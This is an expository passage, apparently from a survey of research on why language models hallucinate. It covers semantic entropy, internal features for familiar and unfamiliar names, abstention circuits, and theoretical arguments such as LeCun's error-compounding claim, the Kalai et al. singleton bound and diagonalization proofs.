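If uncertainty shows up as variation between samples, a program can look for it there. Farquhar and colleagues do this with a measure called semantic entropy, which works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, sampling at temperature 1. The researchers used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Another language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgments.
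3. Work out the probability *p* of each group and calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, adding up over all the groups.

The main version of the method calculates each group's probability from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it works even when only the model's text is available, and it performs about as well. The table applies the simpler version to invented sets of ten answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?"

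| Ten sampled answers | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All say "PanGenome Graph Builder", in various wordings | 1 | −1 × ln 1 = 0 |
| Seven say "PanGenome Graph Builder", two agree on a wrong expansion, one gives another | 3 | 0.80 |
| Each gives a different expansion | 10 | −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 2.30 |
| All say "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" | 1 | −1 × ln 1 = 0 |

A developer could set a threshold, perhaps 1, and have the chatbot decline to answer or search the web whenever the entropy is higher. The last row shows that the method can't detect an error the chatbot repeats every time, since ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones. It would therefore miss many errors by a model that is overconfident in Nakkiran and colleagues' sense, meaning that its answers agree more often than they are right.

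Even so, semantic entropy caught many errors in the chat models that Farquhar and colleagues tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it averaged an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity also scored 0.69, and it did worse when the questions differed from those it had trained on. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

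To apply the method to longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much GPT-4's answers varied. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step introduces its own errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when BSkyB's digital service was launched, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Li and Du also criticize this kind of grouping because the result can depend on the order of the samples and on unreliable judgments about whether two answers mean the same thing. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

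Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "just don't know they know what they don't know". Put less paradoxically, an outside program can extract information about a model's ignorance that the model's individual replies don't express.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model might also have information about what it does not know before it writes anything. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this information in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's vectors, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it.

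The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the cases in between. They then searched for features that were active on one group of names but not on the other.

Some features did this for all four kinds of subject, and the best of them were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B. They also checked the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more often active on these.

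Ferrando and colleagues changed the features' strength to test whether they affect the model's answers or only accompany unfamiliar names. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Altering the model's weights so that it could no longer use the "unknown" feature made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline only slightly less often, but in one case led it to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

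The features also affected recall. Certain attention heads, separate units within the attention mechanism, normally carry facts from a name to the place where the model produces its answer. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less to known names too.

These interventions added a vector about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point. Ferrando and colleagues compared them with equally strong changes to random features, which makes it less likely that disruption alone caused the refusals. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

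The researchers found the features in the base model, which nobody had trained to decline questions. Post-training apparently used a distinction that the base model already made between familiar and unfamiliar names. If so, pretraining supplies some of what a model needs to abstain, even though it doesn't specifically reward abstaining.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how features influence one another between question and answer, and found that the model declines to answer by default. One group of features, active unless suppressed, leads the model to state that it has too little information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses that group and the model answers. When the question was about "Michael Batkin", a name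 the model didn't recognize, the group stayed active and the model declined.

Claude's answer changed when the researchers activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed those for unknown names or for being unable to answer. It then said quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

This mechanism can also fail without any interference. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, that recognition may still suppress the default refusal to answer, and the model then invents a plausible answer. This would help explain why a model makes up details about a minor scientist but declines to discuss a complete unknown. But Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so other mechanisms may matter just as much.

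### A circuit for answering or abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model sometimes answers a question even if it carries information that it can't do so. The study covered ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the questions had no definitive answer. Others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or with one of the necessary documents missing.

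The researchers made a list of tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know". Before a model wrote anything, they compared its highest score for a token on that list with its highest score for any other token. The difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, is positive if the model favors answering and negative if it favors abstaining. The sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

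The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

To find out which parts of the models were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable valve to every attention head and every MLP sublayer, the other main kind of component in each layer. They trained the valves to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while separately pushing all the valves open or all of them shut. Most valves moved the way they were pushed. Those that didn't marked the components that mattered, typically about 5% of the total. The components that favored answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining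 came later and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had built up.

With the abstaining components moderately amplified, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but they also declined 41.5% of the questions they should have answered, up from 32.0%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effects, so neither change made the models much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

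Removing the answering components made many models switch from abstaining to answering, the opposite of what the components' name suggests. These components evidently also help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so the answering and abstaining components don't simply push the model in opposite directions.

The researchers also trained a small network to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences, and it wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The circuit's activity therefore contained the information needed for a better decision, but the models made poor use of it. Semantic entropy did little or no better than chance on this task, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model. That isn't very surprising,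 because a model can consistently decline an unanswerable question or consistently answer it as if it were answerable.

Anthropic's account describes a default of declining, while this one describes an early push towards answering. The two seem to conflict, but the researchers used different methods on different models, which developers may well have trained to decline in different ways. The questions also differed. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results don't directly explain why a chatbot would invent an expansion of PGGB, which has a correct one.

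### Made-up microbes

Münch and colleagues tested whether models would recognize that a subject didn't exist. They invented 200 names for bacteria, 50 of each kind:

- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field";
- invented Latin names, such as *Solispira lumina*;
- a real genus with an invented species name, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*;
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as *Temporibacter coli*.

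Researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of invented bacterial species as limited, moderate or extensive, and told them to reply "NA" if a species wasn't real or they had no information about it. Of 11,399 responses, 66% were "NA" and 33.6% claimed some level of knowledge, which the researchers counted as a hallucination. This figure doesn't measure how often the models invented traits, because the test didn't ask them to describe the bacteria. Claiming limited knowledge of *Mycobacterium ferrum* is a milder error than claiming extensive knowledge, since *Mycobacterium* is a real and well-studied genus.

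The average depends heavily on which models the researchers included, so the range is more informative. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, claimed knowledge of 92% of the invented species, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5 and 0.5% for GPT-5-nano. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is good at telling real species from invented ones. GPT-5-nano also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did, so its low rate probably came partly from a general tendency to answer "NA".

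The wording of the prompt also mattered, at least for weaker models. Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species when the prompt briefly defined the ratings. A longer prompt with an instruction to answer "NA" for unrecognized species reduced the rate only to 97.5%. The rate fell to 74% with a third prompt, which repeated that instruction and added concrete criteria for what counted as knowledge, such as the number of scientific articles about the species.

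The best models are therefore very good at rejecting names that don't exist, at least when asked whether they know them, but that doesn't make them good at recognizing when they lack a particular fact. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the invented bacteria, but on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions also allowed it to abstain, it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The tests differ in many ways, but an important one is that AA-Omniscience asks for details about real subjects, some of which a model may recognize.

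Many obscure facts are about well-known subjects, such as the year a famous bridge opened. A feature that responds to familiar names would be active in these cases and would push the model toward answering, whether or not the model had stored the fact.

Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence of a more specific signal. Among questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined, a feature's activity before the answer helped predict whether the answer would be wrong. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. As a predictor of errors, it had an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance, but a detector based on it would still miss many errors or raise many false alarms. The questions also covered both familiar and obscure subjects, so the feature may partly have reflected how familiar the subject was. A model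 that relied on familiarity alone would decline to say when a bridge it had never encountered opened, but would invent a year for a famous bridge whose opening date it had not stored. A fairer test would therefore use only subjects that the model recognizes, and compare questions whose answers it has stored with questions whose answers it has not.

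## Whether next-token prediction forces false answers

A model may have some information about what it doesn't know and still give a false answer. Some researchers consider this unavoidable, because training rewards text for being plausible rather than true, or because small errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. Kalai and colleagues have also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that closely matches its training text must invent some facts.

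### Plausible text and true text

The argument from the training objective runs as follows:

1. Next-token prediction trains a model to produce plausible continuations of text.
2. A plausible continuation can be false.
3. So people can't rely on a model trained this way for the truth.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater make much the same case when they call a language model indifferent to truth. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, wrote more bluntly that language models "don't know how the world works" and cannot be made factual, but that people are "easily fooled by their fluency".

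The first premise is accurate for a base model, though post-training adds other rewards. The second is plainly true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because both premises could hold even if the most plausible continuation were nearly always true. People could then rely on a model that produced it, whatever its developers had trained it to do.

Predicting text well also requires tracking many facts. Suppose 95% of sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 5% with "Sydney". A model that gives each city 50% has an average loss of 0.69 at that position, while one that matches the actual split has an average loss of 0.20. Training reduces loss, so it pushes the model toward "Canberra". Kalai and colleagues note that language models rarely get national capitals wrong.

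This pressure is much weaker for obscure facts. A sentence that appears once among trillions of tokens hardly affects the average loss, so a model can predict text extremely well without learning it. The argument is therefore strong for facts that few texts state and weakens as more reliable texts state them. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose steeply as matching documents became more common.

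In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman suggested that training data might exert a "gravitational pull towards the truth". LeCun disagreed. He argued that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of what people ask, because people ask similar things, but that training can cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. He said someone could take a question the model answers well, translate a few of its words into another language, and get nonsense.

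That argument concerns unfamiliar questions rather than unfamiliar facts, and it has become much less convincing. The best model now correctly answers 79% of the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience, most of which are private.

LeCun also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that next-word training rewards good sequences of words only indirectly, and that it was "not obvious why this actually works at all". But the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the token losses add up to the loss for the whole text. Training a model on entire texts at once, with the same loss, would therefore reward the same predictions.

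LeCun would rather build systems that learn how the world works from images, video and other data. Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun still sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end, but that claim was about reaching human-level intelligence, not about getting facts right. A better grasp of the physical world might prevent some errors, but it wouldn't supply facts such as what PGGB stands for.

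### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known argument is about how models generate text, not what training rewards. In LeCun's slides it takes up a few lines, which can be set out in full like this:

1. Each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same for every token, whatever came before.
3. Later tokens never bring the answer back.
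4. So an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

The slides describe the problem as not fixable without a major redesign. The table shows what the formula gives for three values of *e*.

| Chance of error per token | 5 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99% | 95% |

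Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 0.69/*e* tokens, where *e* is the error rate per token. That is roughly every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and every 700 at 0.1%. The algebra is sound, so the conclusion depends on the premises.

LeCun has openly acknowledged that his argument assumes errors are independent. He called this "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and he also stated it in the slides for a 2025 seminar at New York University, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

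The argument does not strictly need to assume that errors at different tokens are independent. If errors are permanent, the chance of a correct answer is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where each *e* is the chance of an error at that token if all the earlier ones were right. As the answer gets longer, this product shrinks toward zero if the risk stays above some fixed positive level, but levels off above zero if the risk falls fast enough. With a risk of 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, an answer of any length would be correct about 98% of the time.

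The risk is certainly uneven. In an answer to the PGGB question, most of it falls on the token that opens the expansion, and very little on "stands" or "for". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build their reply to LeCun on this. They divide an answer into *k* key tokens, such as those that commit it to a factual claim, and *n* − *k* others, and estimate the chance of a correct answer as

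(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If the average risk of error per token stays the same, concentrating that risk in a few key tokens doesn't make a long answer more likely to be correct. Suppose that 10 tokens in a 500-token answer each have a 5% risk of error and the others each have a 0.01% risk. The answer is then correct 57% of the time. If every token had the average risk, about 0.11%, the answer would be correct 58% of the time.

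How quickly accuracy falls with length depends on whether longer answers contain more key tokens. If the answer grew to 1,000 tokens but still had 10 key ones, it would be correct 54% of the time. With 20 key tokens, the figure would be about 33%. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. But one of their main pieces of evidence is a finding that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. If 9% of tokens are key in texts of every length, doubling the text doubles the number of key tokens, and accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single test.

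The number of key tokens probably depends on the task. An essay that develops one idea may involve few risky choices after its opening. A biography of an obscure scientist contains a new factual claim every sentence or two, each of which could be wrong, so LeCun's argument has some force for that kind of answer.

The premise that errors are permanent is weaker. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes it explicit in a formal version of the argument, which assumes that adding more tokens to a generated text and to the correct text never brings the two closer together. The paper motivates its analysis with exposure bias. During pretraining a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. One error can therefore lead to others, as when "Polynomial" makes "Gaussian" a likely next word.

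But models can correct themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The probability of error then rises and later falls, which the formula doesn't allow.

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which an answer is either on track or off track and can recover at each token. If an answer on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, and one off track has a 10% chance of returning, the share of answers on track settles at 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%, however long the text becomes. If the chance of returning is also 1%, the share settles at 50%.

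LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the blueprint for systems that can plan an answer before giving it would be "extremely different" from that of current language models. Later thinking models still generate one token at a time, but in a test by Calderon and colleagues, thinking cut GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's recall failures by more than half.

A model can recover from a wrong answer only if it has some sign that the answer is wrong. Miranda focuses mainly on systems with an external checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs. A model that has never learned someone's birthday has nothing to check a date against, so it can revise its answer repeatedly without getting any closer. Arbuzov and colleagues describe a similar limit. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points,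 but they would not expect this method to help when the model lacks the relevant fact.

Errors in short factual answers are the hardest to explain with LeCun's argument. If a typical answer to an AA-Omniscience question is five tokens long, a 1% risk of error per token would make about 5% of answers wrong. GPT-5 was wrong on 49% of the questions. That error rate would require a risk of about 13% per token, yet models make hardly any errors when naming capital cities in answers just as short. The risk of a wrong answer evidently depends much more on which fact the user asks for than on the answer's length.

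### From generating answers to judging them

The September 2025 preprint of *Why language models hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, opens with a question about Adam Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3, prompted to give the day and month only if it knew them, answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01" in three attempts. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

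The theorem in the preprint, which also appears in the 2026 *Nature* article, explains why a base model would produce such dates even if it had trained on nothing but true statements. Roughly, the argument is:

1. A language model can serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid.
2. If the training data doesn't determine which statements are valid, any such judge will make mistakes.
3. A model that matches its training text closely generates errors at least twice as often as it makes mistakes as a judge, apart from two corrections.
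4. Pretraining pushes a model to match its training text in the relevant way.
5. So a base model will generate errors about facts that its training data doesn't determine.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts. Some are valid, and the rest contain an error. They write |V| for the number of valid texts and |E| for the number of erroneous ones, and assume that all the training data is valid. The judge then faces a test in which half the examples come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. It calls a text valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The theorem states that

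error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an erroneous text. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately.

- **An error that the judge accepts.** Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the judge accepts it, the model must give it a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it contributes at least twice as much to the model's errors as to the judge's.
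- **A valid text that the judge rejects.** Suppose that 30% of real text falls below the threshold. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output falls there too. But each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

The bound can be very close to the true error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model has never encountered a person's birthday, always answers with a date, and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, slightly below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date. Half the test consists of valid answers, which makes its misclassification rate 50%. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that the model's error rate is at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The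 true rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because a large δ lowers the bound. If the answer in real texts were the date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time, this model would reply "I don't know" 90 percentage points too often, so δ would be 0.9, enough to reduce the bound to zero.

Calibration in this sense is therefore narrower than good judgment about one's own knowledge. A chatbot that declined whenever it was unsure would be miscalibrated, because people who write about birthdays usually know them, so their text rarely says "I don't know". Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining data doesn't remove the problem, because those examples reflect what their writers didn't know, which may differ from what the model hasn't learned.

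### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are calibrated also works here, because a simple shift of probability would reduce the loss of a miscalibrated model. Imagine multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by some factor *s* and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If real texts lie above the threshold with probability *P*, and the model's own texts do so with probability *Q*, the average loss changes to

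L(s) = L(1) − P ln s + ln(sQ + 1 − Q).

At *s* = 1 the slope of this curve is *Q* − *P*, and its size is δ. If the slope isn't zero, making *s* slightly larger or smaller than 1 would reduce the loss. So if a model has reached a minimum of the loss and is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment, its δ must be zero.

The condition is weak because it concerns a single threshold, and a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would meet it without having learned anything. The condition also fits Nakkiran and colleagues' results for base models that answered questions directly.

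A model could also avoid errors by reproducing random passages from error-free training texts. Like a model that always declines to answer, it would do badly at the pretraining task of predicting text it hasn't seen.

### The singleton rate

To apply the theorem to obscure facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the training data leaves out. They use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If ten examples gave Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each, the singleton rate would be 20%.

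The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be something new. A birdwatcher who has recorded many species only once should expect to see more new ones. Similarly, a collection of text that mentions many birthdays only once probably lacks many others that similar text would mention.

The result concerns arbitrary facts, meaning that the right answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. For a birthday that never appears in the training data, the Kalai and colleagues proof imagines drawing the date only after training has finished. This changes nothing, because the training didn't depend on the date. But it makes clear that no training method can do better than chance at judging which date is right. With *N* training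 examples and probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The table shows this calculation for a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, which makes the term 2/|E| about 0.5 percentage points. The last column comes from a companion result about a simple calibrated method that memorizes every answer in the training data and guesses at random otherwise.

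| Training examples | Allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Maximum error rate of the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 19% | 20% |
| 1 million | 12 points | 8% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 33 points | No minimum | 24% |

The rule of thumb that a 20% singleton rate leads to at least 20% hallucinations thus works well for very large collections but poorly for small ones. More data lowers the minimum only if it also lowers the singleton rate. In the table, the minimum rises with *N* only because a larger sample makes the estimate more certain.

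Real models may do considerably worse than the minimum. The simple method perfectly retains any fact that appears even once in its training data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that models retain little of what appears only rarely. Kalai and colleagues also expect more errors if the training data contains falsehoods or expresses the same fact in several ways.

### A test with controlled facts

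Singletons, or facts that appear only once, are hard to count in a commercial model's training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025) made their own data sets for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and controlled how often each fact appeared. They call singletons "monofacts". Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.

The researchers began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Every fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Such a model can easily combine the start of one true list with the end of another. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 lists and had it generate 10,000 more. As the share of facts appearing only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate, meaning the share of generated lists that were false, rose from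 about 0% to about 50%.

A rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton doesn't violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and the models became less well calibrated as singletons became more common.

Miao and Kearns also gave extra training to four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography contained a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The share of one-off biographies ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again the models invented less when this share was lower.

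The theorem also suggests that a less calibrated model can hallucinate less. Researchers tested this by repeating some of the training examples. When 27.65% of the biographies appeared only once in the training data, repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training reduced the smaller T5 model's hallucinations by about 40%. In GPT-2, repetition at the end of training increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. The GPT-2 result is probably the better guide to chatbots, because GPT-2, like them, is built to predict text from left to right.

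These results support the theorem's main prediction, but the remedy is less useful than a 40% reduction suggests. The researchers measured hallucinations by letting the models choose whom to write biographies about. A model that had seen some biographies many times could improve its score by writing about those people more often, a side effect that Miao and Kearns warn about. When the researchers instead asked for details about a particular person, the share of wrong answers was roughly the same as before the repetition, so the remedy would have done little for someone asking about an obscure person.

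### How far the theorem reaches

The singleton bound depends on facts being arbitrary, as birthdays nearly are. Many other facts aren't arbitrary. An unfamiliar surname can suggest a person's country of birth, and a model can work out that 2,417 + 3,586 = 6,003 even if no document contains that sum. The bound also weakens when there are few possible answers. With 20 wrong answers, the term 2/|E| lowers the bound by 10 percentage points, and for a yes-or-no question the bound no longer sets a minimum error rate.

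A second assumption is that users ask the same mix of questions that the training data answers. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it fails. That seems right for users who ask about more obscure subjects than most texts cover. But a chatbot whose users asked only about Einstein could have an error rate well below the bound.

The theorem assumes calibration, so a badly calibrated model might avoid inventing facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined this possibility using an earlier version of the theorem, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, which had no prompts and no option to decline. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and show that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. If one in a million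 unseen statements is true and the model can't tell which, nearly everything new that it generates will be false. Under the 2024 paper's basic assumptions, enough training text might eliminate hallucination, but Das and Srivastava ruled this out for any model that innovates.

However, their result assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This excludes arithmetic, logic and any other way of reaching new truths from old ones. As Das and Srivastava explain, the framework counts any statement that the source of the training data might produce as a fact, regardless of its meaning. For a model that can reason, the result therefore applies to facts it can't infer, such as a birthday missing from its training data, but not to those it can work out, such as a new sum.

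Invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, are harder to explain with the singleton bound. Published works tend to appear in many places, including journal pages, authors' websites and other papers' reference lists, so few should be singletons. Yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this could be because the model represents titles poorly. These inventions don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but the singleton rate doesn't explain them. Nor does it explain errors on facts that Calderon and colleagues found models had stored but couldn't recall.

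The more general theorem does cover errors caused by a poor model. A trigram model chooses each word from the previous two, so it continues "was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind" at the same rates whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If half the sentences begin with each pronoun, it must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it has trained on. The OpenAI preprint gives a more recent example. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, probably in part because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its working text, reliably counted one D. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but not errors about facts missing from the text they were given, such as a person's birthday.

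According to a passage headed "Not merely autocomplete" in the OpenAI preprint, the analysis covers any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, not only predicting one word at a time. Statistically, according to the same passage, a model's word-by-word output is no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. A system that composed whole answers at once would face the same bound if its developers trained it to match the same text.

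LeCun's proposed redesign has the same difficulty. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described a system that searches for an answer by scoring how well each candidate fits the question, then turns the best one into words. The theorem's calibration condition might not apply to such a system. But if its training data had never included Kalai's birthday, it would have no basis for scoring the right date above the other 364. It could avoid a false answer only by declining to answer, which a chatbot that predicts tokens can also do.

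The theorem leaves that option open because it is about base models. Post-training can move a chatbot away from the distribution of ordinary text, which makes δ large and removes the minimum. In a talk on the OpenAI work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero, and that it hasn't because grading treats "I don't know" as an error. Other researchers argue from computability and finite memory that some errors would remain in any language model. The preprint counters claims of inevitability with the example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would decline nearly every question people ask chatbots.

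## Arguments that no language model can avoid error

Some researchers argue that a language model would make errors no matter how developers trained it, because every model has limited computing power, experience or memory. Most of their theorems show only that a model must err sometimes, not that it must err often enough to matter. A chatbot that gave one wrong answer in a billion would be consistent with these theorems, but hardly anyone would encounter the error.

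### Diagonalization

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that for any language model there is some set of correct answers that it can't fully reproduce. The proof is set in a "formal world" where every question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates in that world if it always gets at least one question wrong, however many correct examples it trains on.

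The proof uses diagonalization, a technique with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list every model at every stage of its training, and every possible question. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. In this invented example with three models, each correct answer is one more than the number in bold.

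| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 10 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **9** | 3 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 10 | **2** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Each model gets two questions right, but the construction guarantees that it gets one wrong. A stronger version makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions. Model 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every later question.

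The proof works because the mathematician chooses the correct answers after looking at the models' answers. Facts about the world, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, don't depend on what a chatbot says. The theorem shows that each model errs in at least one possible world, but it doesn't show that every model errs in ours.

Xu and colleagues list some real problems that are too hard for current models, such as writing out every *n*-character string that can be made from two characters. The time this takes grows exponentially with *n*. But a program can find out what PGGB stands for by looking it up in a table, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computing ability. They also accept that a model can decline any number of questions. Their proof applies only once the model answers a question from outside its training data.

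In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues extend the argument to models that involve chance, as chatbots do when they sample tokens. They also propose two "escape routes", one of which is retrieval, which gives the model outside information.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version of it, but point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that got only the first 20 questions right would be wrong on infinitely many others, but users would ask one of those only about one time in a million.

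Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, with enough correct training data, some method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes. This holds for any set of correct answers and any mix of questions, if the training examples come from the same mix. Their proof uses a program called a rote memorizer, which stores an answer for each training question up to a certain length and returns a blank for anything else. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough examples the program has an answer for nearly everything people ask.

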